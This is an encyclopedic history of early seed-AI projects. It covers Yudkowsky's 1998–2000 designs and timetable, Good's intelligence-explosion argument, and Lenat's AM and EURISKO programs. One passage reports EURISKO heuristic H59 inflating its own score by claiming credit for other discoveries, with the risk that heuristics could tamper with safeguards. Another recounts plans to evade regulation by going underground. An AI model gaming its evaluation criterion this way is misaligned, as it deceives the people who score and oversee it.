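# Early seed-AI projects and why they were given up

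## What a seed AI is and who wanted to build one

A seed AI is a program that understands its own design and source code (the text programmers write) and can rewrite both to become more intelligent. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on artificial intelligence, was using the term by September 1998, just before he turned nineteen, and for several years afterwards he intended to build one. He expected the first version to be less intelligent than a person. It would improve itself, use the added intelligence to find more improvements, and eventually become more intelligent than its makers. He and his friends called the creation of greater-than-human intelligence the Singularity.

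Between 1998 and 2005, a small group around Yudkowsky worked towards building a seed AI. In July 2000 he, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded a nonprofit for this purpose, the Singularity Institute (renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, in 2013). It later became one of the first organisations to study alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals that its makers or humanity intend. At first, however, the founders wanted a self-improving AI as soon as possible, and the technology they feared was nanotechnology.

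### The definition

The fullest early definition came from an argument on the Extropians list, an email list for enthusiasts of advanced technology. In November 1999 a subscriber, Rob Harris, scoffed at talk of a seed AI turning into a self-aware nemesis of humanity, and likened the idea to the evolution of life. Yudkowsky (1999) replied on the 24th, in *Re: AI*, that he had invented the term and that it meant "an AI that understands its own source code, and is capable of rewriting" that code and its own architecture. The AI would redesign itself to be more intelligent, use that intelligence to redesign itself again, and so on. It would stop when it ran out of hardware, or when it became intelligent enough to create "rapid infrastructure", his phrase for nanotechnology, the manufacture of machines atom by atom. He was not worried about the AI becoming a nemesis, and said it would have to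 be self-aware only in the sense of having a model of itself.

Harris then asked what it would mean for a program to "understand" anything. Two days after the first post, Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: seed AI*, answered with a link to the section of his own design document on "Representing, Noticing, Understanding, and Inventing". This was a thin reply to a good question, because the definition depends mostly on what "understand" means. Some computer viruses rewrite their own code to escape detection and gain no ability by doing so. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, calls this mere self-modification and ranks it lowest of three levels. Ordinary self-improvement is the second level, and the highest is recursive self-improvement, in which a system also improves its ability to improve itself. In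 2015 he knew of no working example of the highest level.

Most programs that learn belong on the middle step. As a program learns to read handwriting, each example shifts some numbers inside it and its error rate falls. The procedure that shifts the numbers stays as the programmer wrote it, so the program gets better at reading but not at learning. In February 2002 Yudkowsky, in *Re: Seed AI milestones*, called such learning "weakly self-improving". A strongly self-improving system would deliberately change the contents of its own mind or, going further, its own source code. In September 1998 he had described evolution optimising humans as "A" optimised by "B", and a seed AI as "C" optimised by "C". The economist Robin Hanson quoted this shorthand back to him in *Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*.

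A program can work on itself without starting a runaway, though, as compilers show. A compiler translates source code into instructions a processor can carry out, and a good one makes the result run faster. Since a compiler is itself a program, a programmer can feed it its own source code. Yampolskiy gives illustrative figures of perhaps a 20% gain on the first pass, 3% on the second, and nothing after a few more rounds. The compiler applies its existing techniques faster but cannot devise new ones. Yudkowsky's 1998 design document has a section on such "self-swallowing compilers". A seed AI would have to improve its techniques too, including its heuristics, the rules of thumb that guide a program's search without guaranteeing success. The nearest example he could point to was EURISKO, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat.

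The archives support Yudkowsky's claim to the name, at least on the date. Harris remembered a thread about "seed AI" on a philosophy list some eight months earlier, where he had taken it as a flashy term for artificial life. Yudkowsky said that he had published the term before that, but that others might have reinvented it with a different meaning. On 7 September 1998, *SITE: Coding A Transhuman AI (temp)* (Yudkowsky, 1998) announced a half-finished design document with "The Art of Seed AIs" among its alternative titles. This is the earliest dated use known so far, fourteen months before the definition.

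The meaning stayed fairly steady after that. *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a published*, a May 2000 notice on the Foresight Institute's website, also describes a seed AI as one that can understand and rewrite its own source code. The wiki of the online forum LessWrong later added that the AI does this "without human intervention". This is a substantial change from the 1999 definition, which allowed programmers to go on helping for as long as the program needed them.

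### The older idea

The name was new in 1998. The idea was at least 36 years old, and its best-known author is I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. His argument of 1965 is short enough to set out in steps:

1. Call a machine "ultraintelligent" if it far surpasses any human being at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
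3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines would be better designers in their turn, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow that left human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided that the machine is "docile enough to tell us how to keep ...". Connolly, Althaus and Skipper quote this condition in full in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*, but other writers often omit it. Yampolskiy's quotation of the same passage, for example, stops just before it.

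The first three steps are hard to dispute, given that such a machine exists. The fourth needs more support than Good gave it, though he wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow. If people could design the first ultraintelligent machine, that machine, being a better designer, should be able to design a better one, which gives one round of improvement. For the rounds to continue, each gain in ability has to be large enough to make the next one possible, and the next machine may be harder to design than the last.

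Good had come even closer to a seed AI three years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), where he proposed starting with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Engineers could then probably reach the intelligence of a human baby at many times the expense, and that of a baby Newton for a little more. They could educate this machine, "teach it its own construction" and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good foresaw that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, and suggested letting it improve itself instead. He guessed that the machine would arrive in 1978. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, made a similar prediction in 1966 about programs with a genuine capacity for self-improvement.

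Yudkowsky mostly changed the starting point. Good's 1965 machine already surpasses every human being when the explosion begins. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) described a seed AI that would be "initially dumber than human" and would reach superhuman intelligence by reprogramming itself. This makes the project look more feasible, since nobody has to build a superhuman mind directly. But it also makes the argument harder to defend, because a mediocre mind has to be good enough at programming to improve itself.

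Yudkowsky's version of the missing step was the Transcend Point. Robin Hanson (1998), in *Re: Human AI to superhuman*, quotes him describing it as the "basic hypothesis" of seed AI. Past this point, each gain in intelligence makes the program's code more efficient, which in turn supports more intelligence on the same hardware. Yudkowsky had worked this out in reply to Max More, a philosopher and leading Extropian, who expected human-level AI but doubted that it would lead at once to anything drastically more intelligent. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Human AI to superhuman*, called More's doubt the best objection anyone had raised. He granted that people all have roughly the same intelligence, and that this level could mark a universal bottleneck. But he answered that a human brain never redesigns its own architecture, so its limits are weak evidence about a system that does. He thought a shortage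 of computing power might still hold a seed AI at the human level, for ten years at most.

Hanson was unconvinced. He pointed out that people had been improving themselves in many ways for a long time without any explosion. He also thought Yudkowsky had missed the lesson Lenat drew from his own work on EURISKO, that progress now depended on collecting many small pieces of knowledge. If Hanson was right, a program could understand its own code perfectly and still lack most of the knowledge it needed. Nobody on the list had a program that could settle the matter, and the ten-year limit was a guess.

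### The mailing lists

Nearly all of this took place by email, among people who mostly knew one another online. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2000), in *The Extropian Creed*, called the Extropians "a group of transhumanist futurists centered in California". They were libertarians who wanted to advance every kind of technology as fast as possible. Their mailing list is the main source for the early history of seed AI, but the record is incomplete. The list began with paying members who could not copy posts to outsiders, and a long-time subscriber, Harvey Newstrom, explained in June 1999 that nobody had archived the early days. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: Nextropians*, was appalled and compared the loss to the burning of a great library. The missing posts are unlikely to include an earlier use of "seed AI" by him, but they may well include earlier arguments about machines that improve themselves.

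By the spring of 1999 he wanted a list for people who would do something. Yudkowsky (1999), in *LIST: Singularitarians*, reported the usual complaints about the Extropians list: too little practical discussion, nobody with the resources to act, too many poor posts. He approved each member of the new list himself, and asked for time, brains, influence or money. Brains were in oversupply, so he would relax the standards for "any random millionaire" with an interest. The charter also excluded certain subjects and sent them back to the Extropians. Among them were ethics, apart from brief mentions, and the question whether a future is desirable in principle. (The launch date needs a correction. The charter has Sunday, 11 March 1999, and Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* follows it. But Yudkowsky announced the list on 5 April for launch on 11 April, which was a Sunday;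 11 March was a Thursday.)

The SL4 list opened on 6 February 2000. It was named for "Shock Level Four", the top of Yudkowsky's scale of how strange a future a person can contemplate calmly. The list was moderated, and Yudkowsky (2002), in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, described it as a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" one. Early subjects included a newspaper report that Bill Joy, chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, feared that robots, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could cause something like human extinction. One subscriber, Greg A (2000), in *Re: [SL4] washington post article*, replied by recommending his own company's technology.

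The money and the organisation came from the same circle. Sabine Atkins (*Introducing another Atkins*, 2000) told the Extropians mailing list that she had subscribed since the end of 1998, mostly as a silent reader, and had met her husband Brian there. She was thirty, came from Fürth in Bavaria, had worked as a foreign-language correspondent and was retraining in web development and system administration. By then she was also a director of the Singularity Institute.

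### The danger they had in mind

Good's 1965 paper opens with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". Yudkowsky believed much the same, but his reason was that he expected nanotechnology to produce weapons and governments to use them. On 27 November 1999, three days after defining seed AI, he wrote in *Re: NANO: Custom molecules* (Yudkowsky, 1999) that he feared "nanowar" rather than "grey goo", the scenario of runaway self-copying machines, which he thought any half-sane designer could prevent. His reading about the First World War had persuaded him that in a real war people use every weapon they have. He thought humanity would have a fighting chance if a superhuman AI came first.

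Yudkowsky knew about the danger from AI because a subscriber who signed himself den Otter kept raising it. Den Otter (1999), in *Re: IA vs. AI*, called creating a seed AI and hoping for its benevolence "reckless to the point of being suicidal", arguing that people can hide from nanotechnology or fight it, but can do neither against a superhuman mind. Yudkowsky replied that he had used almost the same words about trying to slow the Singularity down. In January 2000 den Otter proposed that, without evidence either way, they should assume a 50% chance of AI causing human extinction. Yudkowsky (2000), in *Re: transhuman-digest*, answered, "That's good enough for me!" The reply is flippant, but even odds are an improvement if the alternative is near-certain death by nanowar. The argument therefore depends on how sure one is about the nanowar, and his evidence for that came from history books rather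 than data.

In his posts from these years, Yudkowsky was less confident that superintelligences would be benevolent than he later remembered. In December 2004 Yudkowsky (2004), in *Re: Conservative Estimation of the Economic Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that he had once been mistaken about their "inevitable benevolence". But in October 1999 another correspondent, Xiaoguang Li, had suggested that humanity would very probably be insignificant to a superintelligence and would more likely than not fail to survive it. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: The next 100 months*, said that he did not know and put the probability between 10% and 60%. He did not make clear whether he meant the chance of survival or of insignificance, but either way he allowed at least a 10% chance of disaster. He knew the risk and thought it worth taking, and he and his colleagues made it their main subject only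 later.

In June 1999, a subscriber asked Yudkowsky whether he had started to build his AI. Yudkowsky (1999) replied in *Re: Eliezer's Seed AI concept* that neither the hardware nor the programmers were ready, and that he was designing a programming language first. Over the next few years the group produced several design documents, a timetable and part of a programming language, Flare, but no seed AI.

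## EURISKO, the program the designers took as their model

Yudkowsky's model for a seed AI was EURISKO (Greek for "I discover"), a program whose heuristics could rewrite one another. Lenat had been working on it at Stanford University since 1976. Yudkowsky called it the best seed AI in existence and meant his own "Aicore" design to match it. He regretted that Lenat had kept the code closed. Like nearly everyone else, he knew the program mainly from what Lenat wrote about it.

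### AM and the luck of Lisp

EURISKO grew out of Lenat's doctoral project, AM, short for "Automated Mathematician". Lenat gave AM 243 heuristics and 115 concepts from set theory, the mathematics of collections, but no theorem to prove. AM kept an agenda of tasks, worked on the highest-rated one, and used its heuristics to judge whether the results were interesting.

*Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (Lenat, 1983) traces how AM arrived at the prime numbers. One of AM's heuristics was to take an interesting function and look for the inputs that give an extreme output. AM already had a function that lists a number's divisors. A list with only two entries is an extreme output, and the numbers that produce one are the primes. AM also arrived at Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes.

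After about 200 discoveries, AM's results got worse. The journalist George Johnson (1984) reports in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* that the share of good concepts fell from 62.5% to under 10%, as AM turned to concepts like numbers that are both odd and even. Lenat thought the problem was the heuristics, since he had written them for sets and AM was now working on numbers. He added new ones by hand, which helped slightly. The obvious next step was to build a program that could find its own heuristics.

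This took six years, and Lenat learned from the difficulty why AM had worked at all. AM stored each concept as a short test in the programming language Lisp. The test for a "set of sets", for example, checks that a thing is a set and that each of its members is a set. If AM replaced "set" with "list", it got a test for a list of lists, which is also a sensible idea. Mathematical ideas are so short in Lisp that crude edits often turn one into another. Heuristics are longer. Some of Lenat's took more than a page of code for the condition or the action alone, and when he applied AM's methods to them, the results were nearly always useless.

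### How a heuristic could change a heuristic

The solution was to split the heuristics into small pieces. EURISKO stores every concept as a frame, a record with named slots. The frame for an energy gun, a weapon in a war game, has slots for the kind of thing it is, the damage it does and its "Worth", a number from 0 to 1000. The gun's Worth started at 500 and fell to 100 as simulated ships carrying it kept losing.

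A heuristic is a frame too. It has dozens of narrow slots instead of one big "if" and one big "then", including a quick test of whether it might be relevant, a slower test of whether it really is, and separate slots for the actions it can take. *EURISKO*, Lenat's main paper on the program, also from 1983, reports that the average piece of code in a slot shrank from 60 lines to 3, and that edits began to produce usable heuristics again. The kinds of slot were also frames, so the program could add new ones. It added about one for every seven heuristics it found.

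Lenat made no distinction between heuristics about ships or numbers and heuristics about heuristics. Any heuristic could work on any frame, including its own.

His best-documented example concerns a heuristic called H12. H12 had often been useful, and under another heuristic anything with such a record was worth trying to generalise, so EURISKO added "generalise H12" to its agenda. When it reached the task, a third heuristic selected H12's quick relevance test and changed the AND joining its conditions to OR. The new version passed the quick test much more often, but it passed the slower test no more often than before. The quick test also took about as long to run, so the change gained nothing.

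EURISKO deleted the new version and wrote several heuristics that would have prevented the mistake: never replace AND with OR in a condition slot, never generalise the quick-test slot, and never change the main connective in any slot. Most of these were too sweeping, so the program followed each one only some of the time and recorded the results. The first survived, along with a variant of the second. Lenat's *The Nature of Heuristics* had described heuristics as "compiled hindsight", and these rules fit that description very literally.

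EURISKO had thus improved its way of making improvements, though it had learned only to avoid one bad edit. On another occasion, a heuristic that used a lot of computing time worked on its own frame and produced a version that ran only when there was time to spare. The new version did better, and EURISKO retired the original.

The same freedom let heuristics raise their own scores without doing useful work. One called H59 soon reached a Worth of 999, almost the maximum, and Lenat could not at first see why. Whenever a valuable new conjecture appeared, H59 was adding its own name to the list of discoverers. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026), a paper on open-ended AI, describes such heuristics as parasites that captured the criterion scoring them. Heuristics could have tampered with any safeguard in the ordinary code in the same way, so Lenat finally put a small part of the program where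 they could not change it. EURISKO, the program that came closest to a seed AI, worked only after this change.

### The fleets

EURISKO became famous for winning a war game. In Traveller: Trillion Credit Squadron, each player spends a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships, under more than a hundred pages of rules. Lenat, who had never played before, won the national tournament in San Mateo, California, on the July 4 weekend of 1981.

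He had typed in 146 concepts from the game and a conventional starting fleet of twenty large ships. EURISKO then altered the fleet, simulated battles between the versions, and turned the differences between winners and losers into design rules. Johnson says it ran about 10,000 battles. One rule was to choose values that were nearly, but not quite, extreme.

Most rivals entered fleets of about twenty fast, lightly armoured ships, each with one enormous gun. EURISKO's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and equipped with many small weapons. In a typical battle, the first exchange of fire left the enemy with 15 ships and EURISKO with 81. After three more exchanges, the enemy had 1 ship and EURISKO had 46. Most opponents resigned early. The fleet also included a tiny unarmed ship that was almost impossible to hit, an idea that came from a simulated battle in which a lifeboat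 had survived round after round.

The organisers' rule changes for 1982, which included a ban on repairing damaged ships, made the tiny ship nearly worthless. Lenat won again that July with a fleet of mostly very fast, unarmoured ships. Some of EURISKO's general design rules from the first year still applied, and the "nearly extreme" rule quickly led to one of the key ships.

Lenat told Johnson in 1984 that the organisers had "basically asked us not to compete again" and had said they would end the tournaments if he won in 1983. But in his own paper, which he revised in October 1982, he described the rule changes planned for July 1983 and looked forward to the challenge. The request may have come later, but the story still rests on his recollection.

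Lenat openly said that EURISKO had found loopholes, not naval strategy. Under the rules, a hit on the crew cut its number to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, so the ship could fight on as before.

Lenat also acknowledged his own part in the win. The program ran overnight on one or more Xerox Lisp machines, for a total of about 1,300 hours of computing time. Each morning he read the output, deleted heuristics he thought invalid or undesirable, and rewarded those he understood and liked. His impression was that he deserved about 60% of the credit for the win and the program 40%, though he added that neither could have won alone. He does not report a run without his intervention, which would be needed to show how much of the work the program could do by itself.

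Lenat also does not report trying a simpler program on the same game. He called battles "tactically trivial", and the better design usually won, so a player who could simulate thousands of battles had a large advantage however they chose the next fleet. Lenat argued, perhaps rightly, that there were far too many possible fleets for random search, with about fifty settings on each ship and up to a hundred different ships. He says that in simulated biological evolution, another of EURISKO's subjects, random mutation made almost no progress while mutation guided by heuristics made rapid progress, but he gives no numbers.

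### The chips

The chip work is harder to attribute to a quirk of the rules, because a specialist took part. *Heuristic Search for New Microcircuit Structures* (1982), by Lenat, William Sutherland and James Gibbons, reports that three experiments in designing three-dimensional microelectronic devices produced "some novel designs and design rules". EURISKO assembled a device, determined what it did to its inputs, tried to match that to a known function, and rated the device. It soon reproduced the standard transistor and the silicon diode. Lenat attributed this to the language he had supplied, in which these devices could be described briefly, much as mathematical ideas could be in AM's.

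Gibbons, a Stanford professor of electronics, decided they were working at too low a level, so they moved from the motion of electric charges to the paths that current could take. A heuristic about symmetry then led to a small device that computed two logical functions at once, which became the building block for their later designs. Only about one plausible candidate in 500 was interesting, and the search took roughly ten times as much computing as designing the fleets had.

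Another design came from a bug. EURISKO had removed some conditions from a piece of code, including a check for the edge of the grid on which it laid out devices. The program then treated grid cells on the right-hand edge as neighbours of those on the left, and produced a remarkably small memory cell that would work only if it were built on a Möbius strip.

### Why it stalled

EURISKO could carry little more than its general heuristics from one subject to the next. For each new subject, Lenat had to enter the basic concepts by hand, and the program needed a way to run experiments inside the computer. He then had to keep discarding its poor results.

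Even with this help, the returns diminished. In mathematics, Lenat started the program with about 200 concepts and ran it for 500 hours. It considered a thousand more and found 200 of them interesting, including 11 valuable heuristics and 7 new kinds of slot. But "sadly", Lenat wrote, none of the heuristics was a powerful one specific to set theory or number theory, which is what AM had lacked. In the Traveller work, EURISKO at one point made the game a separate topic, ran out of things to try, and some days later merged it back into games in general.

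EURISKO was poor at modifying itself, the ability that matters most for a seed AI. Lenat wanted to represent all of EURISKO's own functions as frames so that it could inspect and improve them, but he finished only about half. EURISKO learned that a fast Lisp test for sameness could sometimes replace a slower one, and made the substitution throughout its own code. This occasionally improved the code, but most of the changes introduced errors. Lenat also stored the program's main control loop as frames so that EURISKO could rewrite it. He wrote that this "has always resulted in bugs" because the program had too little mastery of programming. EURISKO could edit its code but understood very little of it, so it did not meet Yudkowsky's definition of a seed AI.

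In 1983 Lenat thought the way knowledge was represented mattered even more than the discovery of new heuristics. He soon shifted his emphasis to the knowledge itself. LessWrong's entry on EURISKO recounts that the labour of entering concepts for every subject led him to start Cyc, a database of millions of common-sense facts. Hanson accused Yudkowsky of missing this lesson about the importance of knowledge. Yudkowsky could fairly answer that EURISKO never properly tested recursive self-improvement, because it could not improve its own control loop. The papers don't settle the disagreement, since EURISKO was short of both knowledge and programming skill.

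### The critics

The best-known published criticism is about AM, not EURISKO. In "AM: A Case Study in AI Methodology", Ritchie and Hanna (1984) used AM to illustrate their complaint that AI researchers built "large impressive-looking programs" without always stating clearly what theory the programs contained. They wrote that AM's performance was impressive but its techniques were "somewhat obscure", and that other researchers could not build on work like that.

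Lenat and Brown replied in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* that AM drew its power from a large body of heuristics and reached its limit because it could not discover new ones. They also accepted that AM had benefited from the close fit between Lisp and mathematics, as Lenat had already said in his paper on EURISKO. This is a good answer to the charge of obscurity, but if AM owed much of its success to that fit, its success is weak evidence that the same method would work in other subjects. Lenat had needed years of failure with heuristics to find this out.

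Other researchers were disappointed that so little followed. Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, called AM a success for its novel behaviour but a "methodological failure", because nobody had done the follow-up studies that would show what caused its successes and failures. In *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1987) gave Lenat more credit for going back to explain AM's problems, which Haase thought unusual in AI research, but observed that "no generation of automated super-mathematicians appeared". Follow-up studies of EURISKO were even harder because outsiders did not have the program.

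### The code comes back

EURISKO's source code turned up in November 2023, three months after Lenat's death. A programmer who goes by White_Flame was chatting online about Lenat's thesis, which lists the names of the files that made up AM. As White_Flame recounts in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, a search for those names led to SAILDART, a public archive of files from Stanford's AI laboratory. Lenat's old directories there contained AM, EURISKO and material on Traveller. Earlier searches had missed them because the archive kept them behind a password while he was alive. Lenat had said that he kept no copy.

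Another programmer, seveno4, soon had EURISKO running in Medley, a revived version of the Lisp system Lenat had used, "with almost no changes", according to White_Flame. This showed that the program had existed and that the surviving code works, which some people had doubted. The page for the running version, seveno4's *EURISKO*, explains how to start and stop the program but gives no results. No published study of its behaviour seems to have appeared since, and a July 2026 survey, *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, still bases its description of EURISKO on the papers of 1983 and 1984.

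Work on an even older program suggests what such a study could find. *Executable Archaeology* (2026) describes rebuilding the Logic Theorist, a theorem-proving program of 1956, from its published code. The rebuilt version could find the steps of a proof and recognise that a proof existed, but could not put the proof together or print it. The obvious experiment with EURISKO is to give it Lenat's starting fleet and run it for 1,300 hours without anyone deleting its bad ideas each morning.

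## The first designs and the timetable, 1998–2000

Yudkowsky designed his own seed AI before he had read Lenat's papers on EURISKO. He had been looking for Lenat's article since he was about fourteen, and relied on second-hand accounts until he found it. In *EURISKO article obtained*, Yudkowsky (1999) announced on 7 December 1999 that he had a copy of *The Nature of Heuristics*. His first design was fifteen months old by then, and he published a plan for carrying it out less than four weeks later.

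Yudkowsky posted the design, *Coding a Transhuman AI*, in September 1998, in time for a two-week debate on the Extropians list about the singularity as the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge had described it. Hanson organised the debate and, as he recounts in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (1998), had invited 34 people to comment beforehand, of whom 13 did. Yudkowsky's document was only half-finished but already 210 kilobytes long, about the length of a short book. One of its alternative titles was "How to Build a Power in 3 Easy Steps and 35 Hard Steps", where "Power" meant a superhuman intelligence.

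### Domain modules

The basic unit of the design was the domdule, or "domain module", the part of an AI that represents and reasons about one subject. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky gave a one-minute explanation and took the analysis of a company's cash flow as his example. A domdule needs four abilities. He defined them in general terms, but for cash flow they might work like this:

1. Represent: the AI has data structures that mirror the basic elements of the subject, such as payments, dates and balances.
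2. Notice: small pieces of code, or "codelets", attach simple facts to the data. This payment came late, that one resembles last month's, and the balance fell afterwards.
3. Understand: the AI connects these facts to causes and goals. One customer's late payments are causing the shortfall, and this matters because wages are due on Friday.
4. Invent: the AI starts from a goal, say a balance that never falls below zero, and designs a payment schedule that achieves it.

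A programmer would write only the part about cash flow. Other, "architectural" domdules would supply general skills such as tracing causes and planning towards goals. If the AI had learned to look for anomalies in another subject, it would need only a little experience to look for them in cash flow. With a domdule for English, it could answer questions about the accounts.

How much work this saves depends on how easily domdules combine, and Yudkowsky doubted that, at first, they would combine automatically. He thought two domdules might work together only if the designer of one knew about the other. Twenty domdules make 190 pairs, so the work of connecting a library could grow much faster than the library. He hoped that domdules could communicate through the architectural domdules they shared. He called the effort of combining them a key parameter for the industry he wanted to create, but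 he had no estimate of it.

Yudkowsky also meant the design to avoid stalling as EURISKO had. In September 1999, when the Extropians were discussing a self-improving program by Mike Perry that had stalled similarly, he explained why he thought both had failed. A limited set of heuristics can make only a limited set of improvements. Once it has made them, the program may run faster, but it can't improve in any new way. He thought both programs were too simple, and that the part doing the improving was too much like the part being improved. In Elisson, his name for the finished seed AI, the whole mind would work on one domdule at a time. It would also have so many built-in intuitions about causes, similarities and goals that it could find an analogy for almost any process.

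This partly meets Hanson's objection that progress depends on collecting many small pieces of knowledge. Yudkowsky agreed that a mind needs a great deal built into it, but he wanted to build in mechanisms for thinking, whereas Lenat had turned to facts. It is less clear that working on one domdule at a time solves the other problem, because the mind has to use the domdule for tracing causes in order to improve that same domdule.

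### A sense for source code

For a seed AI, the most important domdule was the one for source code. Yudkowsky called it a "codic cortex", after the brain's visual cortex. People see edges and surfaces without effort but have no such sense for programs, so he compared a human programmer to a blind painter working pixel by pixel.

Yudkowsky took as his model the work of David Marr, a neuroscientist who had explained vision as a series of steps from the raw image to solid objects, with an intermediate layer he called "2½-D". In June 1999 a subscriber named Emlyn O'Regan asked whether the AI would live in a simulated world and see it this way. Yudkowsky replied that AIs were already native to code, an environment richer than any human one. He wrote, "What we need is not 2.5D vision; we need 2.5D code."

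Yudkowsky published version 2.0a of the design on 18 May 2000 and announced it to the list with the words "The theory of general intelligence has arrived." Six days later, in *What is a codic cortex?*, Yudkowsky (2000) explained that he meant the analogy with sight to be exact. A codic cortex perceives code but does not write it. It picks out small features and builds them up into larger ones. One of his examples was a null pointer, a reference that points to no valid place in memory. A program that follows such a pointer without checking it will probably crash. A human programmer has to work out that the check is missing, but a codic cortex would perceive the gap as directly as an eye perceives an edge. He suggested one way to build this, which was to simulate each line on about a hundred typical or special inputs and a thousand random ones to get a statistical picture of what the line does.

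The purpose of the code comes later. Someone reading a tic-tac-toe program works up from individual lines to the idea of the game and, unless the program is very small, loses track of how the lines correspond to the idea. An AI with a codic cortex would see all the code and its features at once, as far as its working memory allowed, and form the concept of tic-tac-toe from them. Only then could it imagine new code to fit the concept. Yudkowsky denied that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that had beaten the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had any such sense for chess. It examined the boards in its search one by one and, as he understood it, would never detect a feature that recurred among them.

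The simulation method is the most concrete proposal in these documents, and programmers could have started on it in 2000. The difficulty is in the layers above it. Yudkowsky wrote that a sense is helpless without a larger system to form concepts, but his post does not explain how that system would form them.

The premise that people are poorly equipped for programming is also open to doubt. In the Foresight Institute's *singularity and the codic cortex*, a programmer who started out on punched cards disputes that an AI would be native to programming in a way that humans are not. The programmer argues that people have become much better at programming by handing the clerical work to computers and inventing more abstract languages, so that a few lines now replace a box of cards. If this is right, programmers have already built themselves part of a codic cortex, and an AI would gain less from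 having a real one.

### The deadline

Yudkowsky thought he had about ten years to build a superhuman AI before the nanotechnological war he feared. The Cold War did not reassure him because, he argued in the plan, nuclear weapons have built-in limitations that make nuclear war unlikely, and weapons made with nanotechnology would lack them. He admitted that he found it hard to picture how the disaster would unfold or what the weapons could do at each stage of development.

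To see which technology would come first, Yudkowsky gave each a date, assuming that progress continued at its current rate and that none of the others arrived before it. Eric Drexler, the engineer who had popularised nanotechnology, had predicted it for 2015. Yudkowsky adjusted this for other experts' guesses and recent developments, and gave nanotechnology an even chance of arriving by 2012. He moved this date to 2010 or earlier after reports of breakthroughs and large investments. His date for AI was 2020, and for uploading, the transfer of a human mind to a computer, 2040.

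On these figures, AI would arrive ten years too late. But he thought AI was easy to invest in and fairly easy to speed up, so a determined effort might close the gap. Uploading was thirty years behind and much harder to accelerate, so he ruled it out. He set a target of 2010, and preferably 2005, for a seed AI. He meant these dates as deadlines, and said he did not think either was the most likely date.

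The whole case for haste depended on that ten-year gap, and the dates at both ends were guesses. He acknowledged that he hadn't explained where his numbers came from. If nanotechnology was as far off as AI, there was no race to win, and den Otter's warnings about a superhuman mind deserved more weight. 2010 passed with neither a seed AI nor the kind of nanotechnology Drexler had described.

He also planned for the possibility that nanotechnology would come first. Some people might then survive in space stations, which his group could begin to design in advance. He thought it would be even more effective to design a "brute-force" seed AI and keep it ready for the first computers built with nanotechnology. It would make up for its lack of intelligence by searching through far more possibilities. He left open whether computing power alone could bring it to the human level.

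### An industry to build it

In June 1999 O'Regan asked Yudkowsky whether he had started to build "this beast". Yudkowsky replied that the AI would need enormous computing power. He worried that chip makers would supply it only while ordinary customers wanted faster machines, and ordinary software was ceasing to need them. He wanted word processors and accounting programs to become "scalable", meaning that more computing power would make them better as well as faster, as it did Deep Blue. This required a new kind of software, so he was designing a programming language first. He also needed a computing community that wanted the AI to exist.

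Yudkowsky did not believe that one team could build the AI alone. He argued in the plan that a mind was too complex for any project with a realistic budget, which would spend all its money on a few simple algorithms and on tools. He proposed making the core of the AI, called Aicore, open-source. Anyone would be free to use and improve the code, as thousands of volunteers were doing with Linux. Companies would write domdules for their own needs, and some of their improvements would be added back to the core.

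To interest companies, Yudkowsky proposed a deliberately dull product, a programming tool that would find bugs and make software cheaper to develop. AI firms had a history of attracting investors by promising to replace human experts and then failing to do it. He believed that information technology accounted for half of all capital spending in the United States, so even a modest saving would be worth a great deal. An AI that worked on source code would also already be on the way to working on its own code.

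The Singularity Institute would employ the main developers and pay for the last stage. He estimated that it needed about $100,000 to start and $300,000 to be sure of surviving for three years. He was particularly worried about patents, because a twenty-year patent on an algorithm that every mind needs would outlast his deadline. He proposed a licence under which anyone who built on Aicore would have to let open-source projects use the resulting inventions, patented or not. He was also hostile to regulation. If governments obstructed AI research, he thought the project should be ready to move to Australia or China, or to go underground with encrypted, anonymous development.

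Yudkowsky knew that if the institute tried to impose its direction on an open project, the volunteers could copy the code and develop it separately. He relied on technical excellence and shared ideals to keep them working toward a seed AI. But companies that bought a debugging tool would have no reason to care about that goal, and he still needed them to adopt each new version.

### From Flare Zero to Elisson

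Yudkowsky worked out the stages of his plan backwards from Elisson, the seed AI he designed in 1998, by asking what would have to exist before anyone could build it. In the early hours of 28 April 1999 he saw a route from Flare, his proposed programming language, to a compiler that could improve itself, and from there to the Singularity. He decided that night to write the plan, and announced the finished document, which was more than 400 kilobytes long, on 1 January 2000.

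Planning backwards is a good way to find out what a project needs, but it can't show that each stage will lead to the next. For several stages, Yudkowsky assumed the ability that the stage was supposed to produce.

The route began with Flare Zero, a simplified version of the Flare language. Flare programs would use XML, a text format that labels each piece of information, so that people and other programs could easily attach notes to them. Aicore did not strictly need Flare yet, because its developers could start in Python, an existing language. But Flare was the easiest project on the list, and Yudkowsky thought an early success would bring the institute volunteers and credibility. He had half a megabyte of notes on the language but no finished design, and he accused himself of "aggravated vaporware", meaning that he had advertised software that did not exist.

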